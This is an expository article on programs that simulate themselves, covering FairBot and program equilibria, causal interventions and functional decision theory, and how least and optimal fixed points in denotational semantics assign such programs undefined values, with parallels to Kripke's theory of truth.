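# Programs that simulate themselves without end: least fixed points, undefined values and decision counterfactuals

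## What is a self-simulating program, and what does it mean to set its output?

A self-simulating program runs a copy of its own code, directly or through another program, to find its own output. They appear in game theory when the players are programs that can read one another's source code, and in decision theory when an agent considers what would happen if its own decision procedure returned one action or another. Unless the code contains a condition that ends the simulation, the program runs forever and returns no output.

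The best-known example plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). With the payoffs in Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, two cooperators get $2 each and two defectors get $1 each, while a lone defector gets $3 and leaves the other player with nothing. In the version for programs, each player submits a program that receives the other program's code as input and returns C or D. One natural entry is FairBot:

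```
def FairBot(opponent):
    if opponent(FairBot) == C:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

FairBot runs its opponent, with FairBot itself as the opponent's input, and returns whatever the opponent returned. It returns C against a program that always cooperates and D against one that always defects. Against a copy of itself it never returns, because each FairBot has to finish running another FairBot before it can return C or D, and this nesting has no end.

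Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this an infinite regress in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and they turn instead to programs that search for proofs about their opponents. Self-reference alone does not cause the regress. CliqueBot, which the paper also discusses, compares the opponent's source code with its own and cooperates only if the two are identical. It always halts because it reads the code without running it.

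### Recursion and the base case

A recursive definition defines something partly in terms of itself. For example, the factorial is defined by n! = n × (n − 1)! for n above zero, and 0! = 1. The second clause is the base case, where the recursion returns a value without another call. When FairBot plays against its copy, the recursion has no base case.

It is easy to add one. Give each program a counter n. At n = 0 the program returns C at once; at any higher n it runs its opponent with the counter at n − 1 and copies the result. Write x(n) and y(n) for the outputs of the two copies. Starting from 3,

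x(3) = y(2) = x(1) = y(0) = C,

and the same chain works from any starting number. Both programs halt and both cooperate. But if the programmer writes D in the base case, both halt and both defect, again from any starting number. The instruction to copy does nothing to favour one outcome over the other, so the whole answer comes from the line that the programmer added.

The counter also changes the problem, because each program now copies what the other returns at a lower count, which may differ from what the other returns in the actual game. Suppose one programmer writes C in the base case and the other writes D. If the counter starts at an even number, each program returns its own base value, and if it starts at an odd number, each returns the other's. Either way, one program cooperates and the other defects, although both are instructed to copy. The programs are guaranteed to halt only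 if both pass the smaller number down. If an opponent resets the counter at every call, the regress returns.

### Running oneself through an interpreter

A program can also simulate itself by passing its own code to an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) use the name *apply* for a function that runs a program on given inputs and outputs whatever the program outputs, "if anything". They also assume that every program has access to its own source code. This assumption is harmless because a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves, a technique programmers call quining (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017, *Functional Decision Theory*).

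Take a program P whose only line is "return apply(code of P)", and let x stand for the output of P. The line makes x equal to the output of *apply* on P's code. By the definition of *apply*, that is the output of P, which is x again. So P obeys the equation x = x. A program Q whose only line is "return Q()" obeys the same equation for a more obvious reason. The interpreter adds some work at each level and leaves the equation alone. (An interpreter that stopped after a million steps and returned D would be another matter, but a step limit of that kind is a base case under a different name.)

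### Three examples

Writing a program as an equation leaves out the details of its code. Three small examples are enough for most of what follows. The operation opp swaps the two actions, so opp(C) = D and opp(D) = C.

| Example | Equation | Solutions among C and D | When run | With a counter, and C at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copier | x = x | C; D | never returns | C |
| Self-opposer | x = opp(x) | none | never returns | C from an even start, D from an odd one |
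| Two FairBots | x = y, y = x | both C; both D | never return | both C |

The self-copier runs itself and returns the result, and the self-opposer runs itself and returns the other action. In the case of the two FairBots, FairBot plays against a copy of itself.

Both C and D satisfy the self-copier's equation, and neither satisfies the self-opposer's, x = opp(x). But a machine that follows either equation as an instruction never finishes, because it has to finish computing x before it can finish computing x. Counting solutions among C and D therefore doesn't show what happens when the program runs. (Denotational semantics, the branch of computer science that assigns mathematical objects to programs as their meanings, deals with this by adding a third value, "undefined", written ⊥.) The self-opposer's counter version does return an action, but that action can't satisfy x = opp(x).

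### Setting a variable in an ordinary causal model

To say what it means to set the output of a program, decision theorists borrow from the theory of causal models. A structural equation says how one variable depends on its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill with three of them:

- gas level = gas connected × gas knob
- flame = gas level × igniter
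- meat cooked = flame × meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the cooking from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The other inputs are 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on. Then the gas level is 3, so the flame is 3, so the meat is well done. The model is acyclic, which means that its variables can be listed in an order where each depends only on earlier ones. Computing them in that order gives each variable exactly one value.

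An intervention, usually written do(A = a), replaces the equation for one variable with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. To set the flame to low, we replace "flame = gas level × igniter" with "flame = 1". Solving again gives rare meat, and the gas level stays at 3 because the flame depends on the gas level and not the reverse. Someone who only *learned* that the flame was low would suspect that the gas had been turned down, but someone who set it low by other means, such as the encyclopedia's example of kerosene and a match, would have no reason to. *Interventionist Counterfactuals on Causal Teams* (2019) marks this one-way dependence by writing structural equations with the programmer's sign := instead of an equals sign.

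Self-simulating programs fit badly into this framework. In the definition that Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) use in *Unintended Consequences*, the equation for a variable X may take every variable as input except X itself. This excludes the self-copier and the self-opposer, whether or not their equations have solutions. The two FairBots have the permitted form, but each depends on the other, and Halpern and colleagues, like most of the literature, consider only acyclic models. With feedback, the variables can't be computed one after another, and *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that the modeller has to add conditions to ensure that a solution exists and is unique. Even when a cyclic model has a unique solution, an intervention can leave it with none or several, as Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2016) point out in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models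 with Cycles and Latent Variables*.

### Choosing as if one set the output of an algorithm

The usual motivation for intervening on a computation is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) discusses this case with the payoffs given above. Causal decision theory, the standard academic view, evaluates an act by intervening on the act, which doesn't change what the twin does in another room. If the twin cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 2p dollars on average and defecting yields 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is therefore better by $1 whatever p is. Both twins follow this argument and get $1 each, when both could have had $2.

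Soares and Fallenstein object that the calculation compares situations that cannot occur, since identical algorithms produce identical outputs. Let s be the output of the shared algorithm, and let a := s and b := s be the two acts. The intervention do(a = D) makes the first act independent of s, while the second still depends on it. Soares and Fallenstein propose intervening on s instead. Then do(s = C) gives both players $2 and do(s = D) gives both $1, so the agent cooperates. The general principle, as stated on Arbital, is to choose as if one controls the logical output of one's decision algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares build functional decision theory on this principle and apply it well beyond literal twins, for instance to Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice.

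The forum post *What a reduction of "could" could look like* gives a programming version, in which a decision problem is a program world() that calls a program agent() and returns a payoff. A commenter there describes choosing an output by replacing every call to agent() in world() with a constant, running the result, and picking the constant with the highest payoff. For the twins, world() computes payoff(agent(), agent()). Replacing both calls is the intervention on s, while replacing only one is the intervention on a.

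### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

The output of a deterministic program on a fixed input could not have been different, unlike a flame at 3, which could have been at 1. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a sum. A given decision function returns the same action on the same input in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336 in every possible world. So the question "what if this function had returned D?" is often a *counterpossible*, a conditional whose if-clause is impossible. They call the lack of a satisfactory account of such conditionals the main drawback of their theory relative to causal decision theory. Their working solution is to assume a graph that already records how logical facts depend on one another and apply the ordinary do operation to it, but they leave open where the graph comes from. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), which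 recasts functional decision theory as an intervention on the agent's decision rule, leaves much the same question open and says that something like a formal theory of logical causality would be needed.

This worry has practical consequences. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that always returns "Low", and a procedure that rates each option by the consequences it can prove would follow. The procedure can prove that the agent never returns "Med". Because anything follows from a false premise, it can also prove that if the agent returns "Med", the best possible outcome results, and it may recommend "Med" on that basis.

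Surgery on equations avoids this particular problem, and the self-opposer is the simplest example. Adding the assumption x = C to the equation x = opp(x) gives C = D. The intervention do(x = C) instead deletes x = opp(x) first, leaving only x = C, so no contradiction arises. But surgery gives no reason to think that the altered system describes what *would* have happened.

Some critics doubt that the impossible supposition is necessary. Schwarz asks why the agent should not suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is a contingent claim. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, develops a similar idea in which "the agent's algorithm" refers, in each possible world, to whatever algorithm the agent uses there, so the supposition is no longer impossible. This seems right for human beings, who rarely know what function they compute. Kocurek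 grants that it may not help an artificial agent with access to its own source code, as a self-simulating program has, because such an agent may be certain which function it is running.

Self-simulation adds a complication that these papers mostly leave aside. If a program halts, setting its output replaces one value with another. The self-copier has no output, so do(x = C) gives it one. Undefined values can still remain elsewhere in the model, because an intervention replaces only one equation and leaves any loop among the others intact. A calculation of what would follow if the agent cooperated can therefore depend on a program that never returns.

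Cooper and colleagues leave the outcome and the expected utility undefined when programs fail to halt against each other, and they count only programs that do halt as possible best responses. Arbital reports that logical decision theorists think a rational choice can never be undefined. But even an agent that always returns an action may have to ask what would happen if it returned a different one. This leaves open whether the answer can be "it never halts" after the intervention has fixed that different action.

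## Why does the least fixed point give such a program no value?

Ordinary equations poorly describe a program that never returns. *Lecture Notes on Denotational Semantics* (Lennon-Bertrand, 2024) gives two examples. No function on the integers satisfies f(x) = f(x) + 1, and every function satisfies f(x) = f(x). Both definitions loop forever when run as programs, like the self-opposer and the self-copier.

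The remedy is to allow functions that have no value at some inputs. The function with no value at any input satisfies both f(x) = f(x) + 1 and f(x) = f(x), since both sides of each equation are then undefined at every x. It is the only solution of the first equation, but the second has many others, so choosing it for the second program requires a reason, which comes from an ordering of the possible values.

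### The flat domain and the information order

Adding a third element, ⊥ (pronounced "bottom"), to the two actions C and D gives the flat domain {⊥, C, D}. The new element stands for "no output so far, and perhaps never". The domain's order, ⊑, compares how much information two elements carry, and x ⊑ y holds exactly when x = ⊥ or x = y. So ⊥ lies below both actions, and neither action lies below the other.

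```
  C     D
   \   /
     ⊥
```

The order ranks values by how much information they give about a program's output, not by payoff. ⊥ ⊑ C means only that someone still waiting for a program knows less about its output than someone who has seen it return C. Moving up the order adds information and never retracts any. A program that has not returned may still return C, after which its output will not change to D.

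With several programs, we compare the outputs one by one, so (x, y) ⊑ (x′, y′) holds if x ⊑ x′ and y ⊑ y′. For example, (⊥, ⊥) ⊑ (⊥, C) ⊑ (C, C), while (⊥, C) and (C, ⊥) are not comparable. We compare functions input by input, so f ⊑ g holds if g agrees with f wherever f has a value, even if g also has values at other inputs.

### Monotone and continuous functions

A self-simulating program computes its output from the output of its simulated copy by some function F, so its output x satisfies x = F(x). For the self-copier, F(x) = x. For the self-opposer, F(x) = opp(x), where opp must also be defined at ⊥. The self-opposer swaps the action its simulated copy returns, so if the copy never returns one, neither does the self-opposer, and opp(⊥) = ⊥.

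A function F is monotone if x ⊑ y implies F(x) ⊑ F(y). In other words, when its input becomes more defined, its output may gain information but can't lose or change any. Scott and Strachey (1971), in *Toward a Mathematical Semantics for Computer Languages*, argue that any reasonable function ought to have this property. To see why a program can't do without it, suppose that F(⊥) = D and F(C) = C. A program for F would have to return D if its input never arrived. But at no point could it be sure that the input would never arrive, and if it gave up and returned D, the input might turn out to be C a moment later. (The same restriction will matter when an agent tries to attach a payoff to an option whose outcome is undefined.)

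Only 11 of the 27 functions from the flat domain {⊥, C, D} to itself are monotone. If F(⊥) = ⊥, then F(C) and F(D) can take any values in the domain, which gives nine monotone functions. If F(⊥) = C, then F(C) and F(D) must both be at or above C. Only C is, so F is the constant function C. By the same argument, if F(⊥) = D, then F is the constant function D.

A function with F(⊥) = ⊥ is called *strict*. So every monotone function on the flat domain is either strict or constant. Lennon-Bertrand sets this as an exercise for flat domains in general. This fact explains why self-simulation produces so little.

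Kleene's theorem also requires continuity. A chain is a sequence x₀ ⊑ x₁ ⊑ x₂ ⊑ …, and its least upper bound, written ⊔xₙ, is the lowest element that lies at or above every term. It contains all and only the information in the chain. A monotone function F is continuous if F(⊔xₙ) = ⊔F(xₙ) for every chain, which means that applying F to the least upper bound gives only the information already obtained by applying F to the terms.

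On {⊥, C, D} every monotone function is continuous, because a chain can rise only once, from ⊥ to an action. On larger domains, a monotone function can fail to be continuous. O'Connor (2023), in *Denotational Semantics*, gives an example on the real numbers, with −∞ and ∞ added and the usual order ≤. Let F(x) be arctan x for negative x, and 1 for every other x. Applying F repeatedly, starting from −∞, gives about −1.57, −1.00, −0.79 and further values that climb towards 0. But F(0) = 1, so 0 is not a fixed point. The only fixed point is 1, which the sequence can't approach because it stays below 0.

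### Kleene's fixed point theorem

A *domain* is a set with an order of this kind, a least element ⊥, and a least upper bound for every chain. By Kleene's theorem, every continuous function F from a domain to itself has a least fixed point. This is the least upper bound of ⊥, F(⊥), F(F(⊥)) and so on, written ⊔Fⁿ(⊥), where Fⁿ(⊥) is the result of applying F to ⊥ n times.

To prove this, we first show that these elements form a chain. We have ⊥ ⊑ F(⊥) because ⊥ is below everything. Since F is monotone, applying it to both sides gives F(⊥) ⊑ F(F(⊥)), and so on. The chain therefore has a least upper bound, p.

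Next, p is a fixed point. By continuity,

F(p) = F(⊔Fⁿ(⊥)) = ⊔Fⁿ⁺¹(⊥).

The right-hand side is the least upper bound of the same chain without its first term, ⊥. Removing ⊥ does not change the least upper bound, so F(p) = p.

Finally, p lies at or below every fixed point. Let q be any element with F(q) = q. Then ⊥ ⊑ q, and whenever Fⁿ(⊥) ⊑ q, monotonicity gives Fⁿ⁺¹(⊥) ⊑ F(q) = q. So q is at or above every term of the chain, and hence at or above p.

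This supplies the missing reason for choosing the undefined function as the solution of f(x) = f(x). The construction starts with no information and adds only what F produces from the information already there. It never has to guess, and its result can't conflict with any other solution. (Whether a decision theorist might have reasons of another kind to prefer one of those other solutions is a separate question.)

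Stephen Kleene published the original theorem in 1952, for functions on the integers. According to de Bakker's *Least Fixed Points Revisited*, programming theorists made only tentative use of it until 1969, when Hans Bekić, David Park, and the pair of Dana Scott and de Bakker independently arrived at similar methods. Scott and Christopher Strachey then set out a general programme in which the meaning of every phrase of a programming language is a mathematical object, and the meaning of a recursive command is a least fixed point. Their domains also contained a top element, ⊤, for "overdefined" values, although they admitted that its use was less obvious than that of ⊥. Lennon-Bertrand's definition of a domain omits ⊤. *Fixpoint Approach to the Theory of Computation* (Manna and Vuillemin, 1972) turned the theory into a practical method for proving programs correct.

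### Factorial, one input at a time

The factorial shows what the construction does with a program that returns. The unknown is now a whole function f on the natural numbers. F takes a candidate f and produces the function that sends 0 to 1 and sends any larger n to n × f(n − 1). Manna and Vuillemin work through the rounds, starting from the function that is undefined everywhere:

| Round | f(0) | f(1) | f(2) | f(3) | f(4) |
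|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| 1 | 1 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | ⊥ |

In round 1, the base case gives f(0) = 1 without using f. Every other input n gives n × ⊥, which is ⊥. In round 2, f(0) is available, so f(1) = 1 × 1, and each later round defines one more input. After i rounds, f(n) is n! for every n below i and ⊥ for the rest. The defined inputs are those a machine can handle with fewer than i nested calls.

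No single round defines the factorial for every input, but each input gets its value in some round, and the least upper bound of the rounds combines all these values. A property that holds after every round can fail to hold for this limit. Manna and Vuillemin point out that "f is undefined somewhere" is one such property.

Round 1 relies on the fact that "if … then … else" needs only the test and the branch that the test selects. The conditional is therefore monotone but not strict in all its inputs, as Tzameret (2000) notes in *Fixpoints*. For n = 0, the unused branch contains f(−1), which has no value. If the conditional were undefined whenever either branch was, even 0! would be ⊥. Without some non-strict operation like this, a base case could never take effect.

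For the FairBots with a counter, round 1 likewise defines both outputs for counter value 0, round 2 defines them for counter value 1, and so on.

A base case helps only if the recursion reaches it. Manna and Vuillemin give the example of a function f of two integers, x and y. When x = y, f(x, y) returns y + 1. Otherwise, it returns f(x, f(x − 1, y + 1)).

To compute f(2, 0), a machine needs f(1, 1), which is 2, and then f(2, 2), which is 3. To compute f(1, 0), it needs f(0, 1), which needs f(−1, 2), and so on. The gap x − y falls by 2 at each inner call, so if it starts odd, it skips zero and the recursion never stops. The function f(x, y) = x + 1 satisfies the equation everywhere. The least fixed point equals x + 1 only where x is at least y and the gap is even, and is undefined elsewhere.

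### The self-copier and the self-opposer

The self-copier and the self-opposer have no base case. For the self-copier, F(⊥) = ⊥, and for the self-opposer, opp(⊥) = ⊥, so every later round gives ⊥ again. The table lists all the fixed points for these programs and for the two FairBots, and includes FairBot against a program that always cooperates for contrast.

| Example | F | Rounds, starting from ⊥ | All fixed points | Least fixed point |
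|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copier | F(x) = x | ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, … | ⊥; C; D | ⊥ |
| Self-opposer | F(x) = opp(x) | ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, … | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Two FairBots | F(x, y) = (y, x) | (⊥, ⊥), (⊥, ⊥), … | (⊥, ⊥); (C, C); (D, D) | (⊥, ⊥) |
| FairBot and a constant cooperator | F(x, y) = (y, C) | (⊥, ⊥), (⊥, C), (C, C), (C, C), … | (C, C) | (C, C) |

Allowing the undefined value ⊥ gives the self-copier a third solution and the self-opposer its first. A Stanford course handout, *Recursive Functions and Fixpoints* (1982), makes the corresponding point about the program loop(n) = loop(n) + 1. If loop(n) has to be a number, subtracting it from both sides gives 0 = 1. If it can be undefined, there is no contradiction, because ⊥ + 1 = ⊥. Similarly, x = opp(x) leads to C = D if x has to be an action, but if x can be undefined, ⊥ solves the equation.

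More generally, Kleene's theorem guarantees that every equation x = F(x) with a continuous F has a solution once ⊥ is available. The guarantee depends on the kind of function as well as on ⊥. If we redefined opp so that opp(⊥) = C, the equation x = opp(x) would again have no solution, even in {⊥, C, D}, and the rounds would go ⊥, C, D, C, D without ever settling. The redefined function isn't monotone, so no program that waits for its input can compute it.

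A single self-simulating program with no other input can return an action only if it would have returned the same action without the simulation. The program's F is monotone, so it is either strict or constant. If F is strict, then F(⊥) = ⊥ and the rounds never leave ⊥. If F is constantly C or constantly D, round 1 produces that action and nothing changes afterwards. So if the program's output depends at all on what its simulation returns, its value is ⊥.

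With two or more programs, F is sometimes neither strict nor constant. In the last row of the table, the constant cooperator returns C without running anything, and FairBot takes that value one round later. When two FairBots play each other, neither ever has a value for the other to take.

### From equations to runs

So far, ⊥ is only a solution of an equation. A machine running the self-copier also never returns, but that is a separate fact, and connecting the two in general takes a theorem. Plotkin (1977) proved one for PCF, a small programming language with numbers, truth values, conditionals, functions and a recursion operator. Let M be a complete PCF program, one that should produce a number or a truth value, and let c be a number or truth value. Then running M returns c if and only if the least-fixed-point semantics gives M the value c.

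A program that returns c also has the mathematical value c, because each step of a run leaves that value unchanged. The converse, called *adequacy*, is harder to prove. It says that a program with the value c returns c after finitely many steps. Plotkin's proof replaces each use of recursion with finite approximations, which unroll the recursion a fixed number of times and return no value if more are needed. If the full program has the value c, then some approximation also has it, by the construction of the least fixed point. Plotkin shows that this approximation returns c, and that the full program therefore returns c too.

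No number or truth value in PCF has ⊥ as its meaning, so a program has the value ⊥ exactly when running it returns nothing. A calling program never receives ⊥, and one that needs the missing output waits forever. An error code is different because a program returns it, and the caller can receive it and act on it. We could add an error code to the flat domain as a third element above ⊥, next to C and D.

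The small examples translate directly into PCF, with "true" for C and "false" for D. Lennon-Bertrand also gives a direct proof that the self-copier, written in PCF as fix(fun x. x), never returns. If some finite run of it ended with a value v, there would be a shortest such run. By the rule for recursion, that run applies the function "fun x. x" to the self-copier, and the function returns its input. The shortest run would therefore contain a still shorter run of the self-copier that ends with v, which is a contradiction. The self-opposer also never returns, by adequacy, because its least fixed point is ⊥.

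This applies to programs that use a simulated copy only by running it and waiting for the result. CliqueBot instead compares source code, so it can treat two opponents differently even if they always return the same actions. Its action is therefore not a function of the opponent's output.

### Call-by-value and call-by-name

A program's F depends on the programming language as well as on the code. Under *call-by-value*, a machine evaluates a function's argument before it runs the function. Under *call-by-name*, it passes the argument unevaluated and evaluates it only if the function needs it. Tzameret gives C, Lisp and Scheme as examples of call-by-value languages, and Algol and Haskell as examples of call-by-name. Plotkin's PCF is also call-by-name.

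Manna and Vuillemin show the difference with the program

g(x, y) = if x = 0 then 1 else g(x − 1, g(x, y)).

To evaluate g(1, 0), the machine has to evaluate g(0, g(1, 0)), since 1 is not 0. Under call-by-name, it runs g with x = 0 and returns 1 without evaluating the second argument. Under call-by-value, it has to evaluate the second argument first. That argument is g(1, 0), the call it started with, so it never returns.

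As Manna and Vuillemin read the equation, its least fixed point is 1 for every x ≥ 0. They therefore concluded that call-by-value can fail to compute the least fixed point, and described two possible reactions. Language designers could switch to evaluation rules that do compute it, or theorists could stop proving things about functions that real programs don't compute.

De Bakker disagreed with the premise and held that both rules compute least fixed points, but of different functionals (a functional is a function that takes functions as inputs, like the F for the factorial). The call-by-name functional sends g to the right-hand side of the equation as it stands. The call-by-value functional does the same, except that its result is ⊥ whenever x or y is ⊥.

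Working through the rounds confirms this. With the call-by-name functional, round 1 gives g(0, y) = 1 for every y, including ⊥. In round 2, g(1, 0) is g(0, ⊥), which is 1, and each later round adds one more value of x. With the call-by-value functional, round 1 gives g(0, y) = 1 only if y is a number. In round 2, g(1, 0) is still g(0, ⊥), which is now ⊥ and remains so in every later round. The least fixed point is defined only at x = 0, exactly where a call-by-value machine returns.

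De Bakker's account seems better, and Manna and Vuillemin come close to it. For call-by-value languages, they propose changing the program's test to "x = 0 and def(y)", where def(y) is true if y has a value and undefined if it doesn't, and then taking the least fixed point of the changed program. This gives the same function as de Bakker's call-by-value functional, so the remaining dispute is mostly about which functional should count as the meaning of the original program.

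A program that runs itself, ignores the result and returns C has a value in some languages but not in others. In a language that runs the simulation anyway, F(⊥) = ⊥ and F(C) = F(D) = C, so the least fixed point is ⊥ and the program never returns. In a language that skips unused work, F(⊥) is also C, so the least fixed point is C and the program returns C. The self-copier, the self-opposer and the FairBots all need the result of the simulation, so they have no value in either kind of language.

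### Why no program can test for ⊥ in general

No program can decide whether an arbitrary program's value is ⊥. By adequacy, such a program could also decide whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, which is the halting problem and is undecidable. Lennon-Bertrand explains that PCF can express every computable function, so restricting the question to PCF programs doesn't make it easier.

The standard argument for why this is impossible uses a program much like the self-opposer. Suppose that halts(p) could always correctly return yes or no to whether p halts, for any program p. We could then write a program T that calls halts on its own code, runs forever if the answer is yes, and returns C if the answer is no. Either answer would be wrong about T, so halts cannot exist.

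Monotonicity rules out a test that runs a program and waits to see whether it returns anything. The argument with T also rules out any test that studies the program's source code.

If a program's value is C, anyone can still find this out by running it for long enough. But there is no waiting time, fixed in advance for all programs, after which a lack of output proves that the value is ⊥. The test def(y) in Manna and Vuillemin's changed program is consistent with this limit, because it is true when y has a value and is never false.

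The result also doesn't rule out proofs that particular programs never halt. Small systems of equations like those in the table can even be checked mechanically. Suppose there are n variables with values in {⊥, C, D}, and each right-hand side is a monotone function with a known table of values. Each round of Kleene's construction either changes nothing or gives an action to at least one more variable. After at most n rounds, nothing more can change, and every variable that is still ⊥ is ⊥ in the least fixed point. One round is enough to show that the two FairBots both have the value ⊥.

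An agent that already has the equations can therefore establish in finite time that some output is ⊥. An agent that has only source code can't always do this, because a method that reduced every program to such a table would solve the halting problem. An agent that works out that its own code would loop, and returns C for that reason, is running different code. Its analysis has become a base case, so it no longer obeys the equation it analysed, just as the self-copier with a step limit no longer obeys x = x alone.

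## Could another solution be chosen instead?

The equation x = x has three solutions, C, D and ⊥, and Kleene's construction selects ⊥. Choosing C or D instead would not contradict any result a machine returns. Cadiou (1972) proved in *Recursive Definitions of Partial Functions and Their Computations* that every fixed point of a recursive definition extends the function that a machine computes from it, so if a run returns an action, every solution contains that action. Solutions differ only on runs that never return, where the least fixed point has no value and the others may have one.

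Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) study games between programs by looking directly for fixed points among strategies that depend on the opponent's output. Barasz and colleagues object that many interesting cases have several fixed points or none, so the approach doesn't correspond to an algorithm. Adding ⊥ gives a fixed point to the cases that had none, but the cases with several still need a rule for choosing one.

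### The optimal fixed point

Manna and Shamir (1975) criticised the least fixed point and proposed a replacement that extracts "the maximal amount of valuable information" from a program. Their idea applies to the self-ignorer, the program from the previous section that runs itself, ignores the result and returns C. In a language that waits for the simulation to finish, the program's least fixed point is ⊥. But C also solves its equation and D doesn't, so C is the only action the program could return.

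Manna and Shamir choose a solution by comparing each one with all the others. Two fixed points are consistent if they agree wherever both have a value. A fixed point is *generally consistent* if it is consistent with every other fixed point, and the *optimal fixed point* is the most defined of these. Charguéraud's *The Optimal Fixed Point Combinator* describes it as the most defined solution that can be extracted from the equation "without making arbitrary choices". Where two solutions give different values, the equation allows both, so choosing either one would be arbitrary.

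The self-ignorer's optimal fixed point is C, because C conflicts with no other fixed point. The self-copier's is ⊥, because C and D are both fixed points and conflict with each other. The two FairBots also stay undefined, because the solution where both play C conflicts with the one where both play D. The self-opposer's only fixed point is ⊥.

Manna and Shamir proved that an optimal fixed point always exists. For a finite system of monotone equations, the proof is short. The least fixed point lies below all the others, so it is generally consistent, and at least one such fixed point exists. Let j combine the values of all the generally consistent fixed points, which never conflict. Each such fixed point g satisfies g ⊑ j, so g = F(g) ⊑ F(j), and therefore j ⊑ F(j). Applying F to j repeatedly can only add values, so it eventually reaches a fixed point p.

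We still have to show that p is generally consistent. Let q be any fixed point. Since q doesn't conflict with j, we can combine the two into j ⊔ q. By the same reasoning as before, applying F repeatedly to j ⊔ q leads up to a fixed point r. This r lies above q, and it also lies above p because r is above j and F is monotone. Since p and q both lie below r, they can't conflict. Hence p is generally consistent, so j already contained all its values, and p = j.

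Oddly, the rule's choice can depend on a branch that no run of the program reaches. If we change the self-copier so that it still returns C when its copy returns C but loops forever when its copy returns D, then F(C) = C and F(D) = ⊥. D is no longer a solution, so the optimal fixed point becomes C, even though the program still returns C only if its copy does. Of the nine strict functions on {⊥, C, D}, all have ⊥ as their least fixed point, but four have an action as their optimal fixed point. These four are the self-ignorer, the changed self-copier, and the counterpart of each for D.

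The self-ignorer has a better claim to its action, because some machines do return it. Cadiou considers the definition

F(x) = if F(x) = 0 then 1 else 1.

A machine that evaluates the test first never returns. But if the machine may replace "if A then B else B" with B, it returns 1 immediately. The least fixed point is then also 1, as in a language that skips unused work. This replacement doesn't help the half-disabled self-copier, because its two branches differ.

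A solution with a value everywhere need not be optimal. In Manna and Vuillemin's equation from the previous section, f(x, y) is y + 1 when x = y, and f(x, f(x − 1, y + 1)) otherwise. Besides x + 1, the equation has another total solution, h, which equals x + 1 when x ≥ y and y − 1 when x < y. If we substitute h into the equation and x − 1 ≥ y + 1, the inner call gives x and the outer call gives h(x, x) = x + 1, as required. For any other unequal x and y, the inner call gives y, and the equation reduces to h(x, y) = h(x, y). At (0, 1) the two solutions give 1 and 0, so the optimal fixed point has no value there.

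For a finite table of equations, one can find the optimal fixed point by listing every assignment of ⊥, C and D and comparing the ones that are solutions. In general it isn't computable, and Charguéraud suggests that this is probably why the theory had little influence on the study of programs. To see why it isn't computable, take any program M and define a function g on the natural numbers. If M halts within n steps, g(n) loops forever. Otherwise g(n) runs g(n + 1), waits for the result and returns C.

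If M halts after k steps, then g(k) has no value, so g(k − 1) has none either, and so on down to g(0). If M never halts, there are two solutions, ⊥ everywhere and C everywhere, and the second is optimal. A method for computing optimal values would therefore return C for g(0) exactly when M runs forever. Running this method alongside M would decide whether M halts, which no program can do in general. The least fixed point avoids this problem because it is ⊥ everywhere whether or not M halts.

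Charguéraud still recommends optimal fixed points for circular definitions in logic, where a definition has to pick out a function but no machine has to run it. A construction by rounds can also reach other fixed points. Manna and Shamir (1977), in *The convergence of functions to fixedpoints of recursive definitions*, start from an arbitrary function instead of ⊥ and use a different notion of convergence, under which the sequence always reaches a fixed point "close" to the start. For the self-copier, the sequence stays at whichever of C or D it starts from. Choosing the starting point therefore determines the solution, much as the programmer's base case decided the outcome for the FairBots with a counter.

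### Truth-tellers and liars

Saul Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, also from 1975, uses nearly the same mathematics for sentences about their own truth. The truth-teller is "This sentence is true", and the liar is "This sentence is not true". Kripke allows a sentence to be true, false or neither, and requires that any sentence φ have the same value as "φ is true". If x is the sentence's value, this requirement is x = x for the truth-teller and x = not x for the liar, where the negation of "neither" is "neither". With C for true, D for false and ⊥ for neither, these are the equations of the self-copier and the self-opposer.

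The self-ignorer also has a counterpart, the "tautology-teller" that Walsh (2024) discusses in *Modal definability in Kripke's theory of truth*. It amounts to "This sentence is either true or not true". Walsh uses Kleene's strong three-valued logic, in which "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, false if both are false, and neither otherwise. So "x or not x" is true when x is true or false, and neither when x is neither.

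A fixed point in this theory assigns a value to every sentence of the language at once. The minimal fixed point is built up from sentences that don't contain the word "true". "Snow is white" gets its value from the colour of snow, then "'Snow is white' is true" gets the same value, and so on. A sentence is *grounded* if it is true in every fixed point or false in every fixed point. Ungrounded sentences are neither true nor false in the minimal fixed point.

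The truth-teller, the liar and the tautology-teller are all ungrounded, meaning that they have no truth value in the least fixed point. They differ only in the other fixed points. The liar is neither true nor false in any fixed point, which makes it paradoxical by Kripke's definition. The truth-teller is true in some fixed points and false in others, while the tautology-teller is true in some and false in none.

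Kripke calls a fixed point *intrinsic* if it is consistent with every other fixed point, and a sentence intrinsic if it is true or false in such a fixed point. Manna and Shamir call the same property of fixed points general consistency. The tautology-teller is intrinsic, but the truth-teller is not. The existence argument above, continued through infinitely many rounds, also gives a largest intrinsic fixed point, the counterpart of Manna and Shamir's optimal fixed point.

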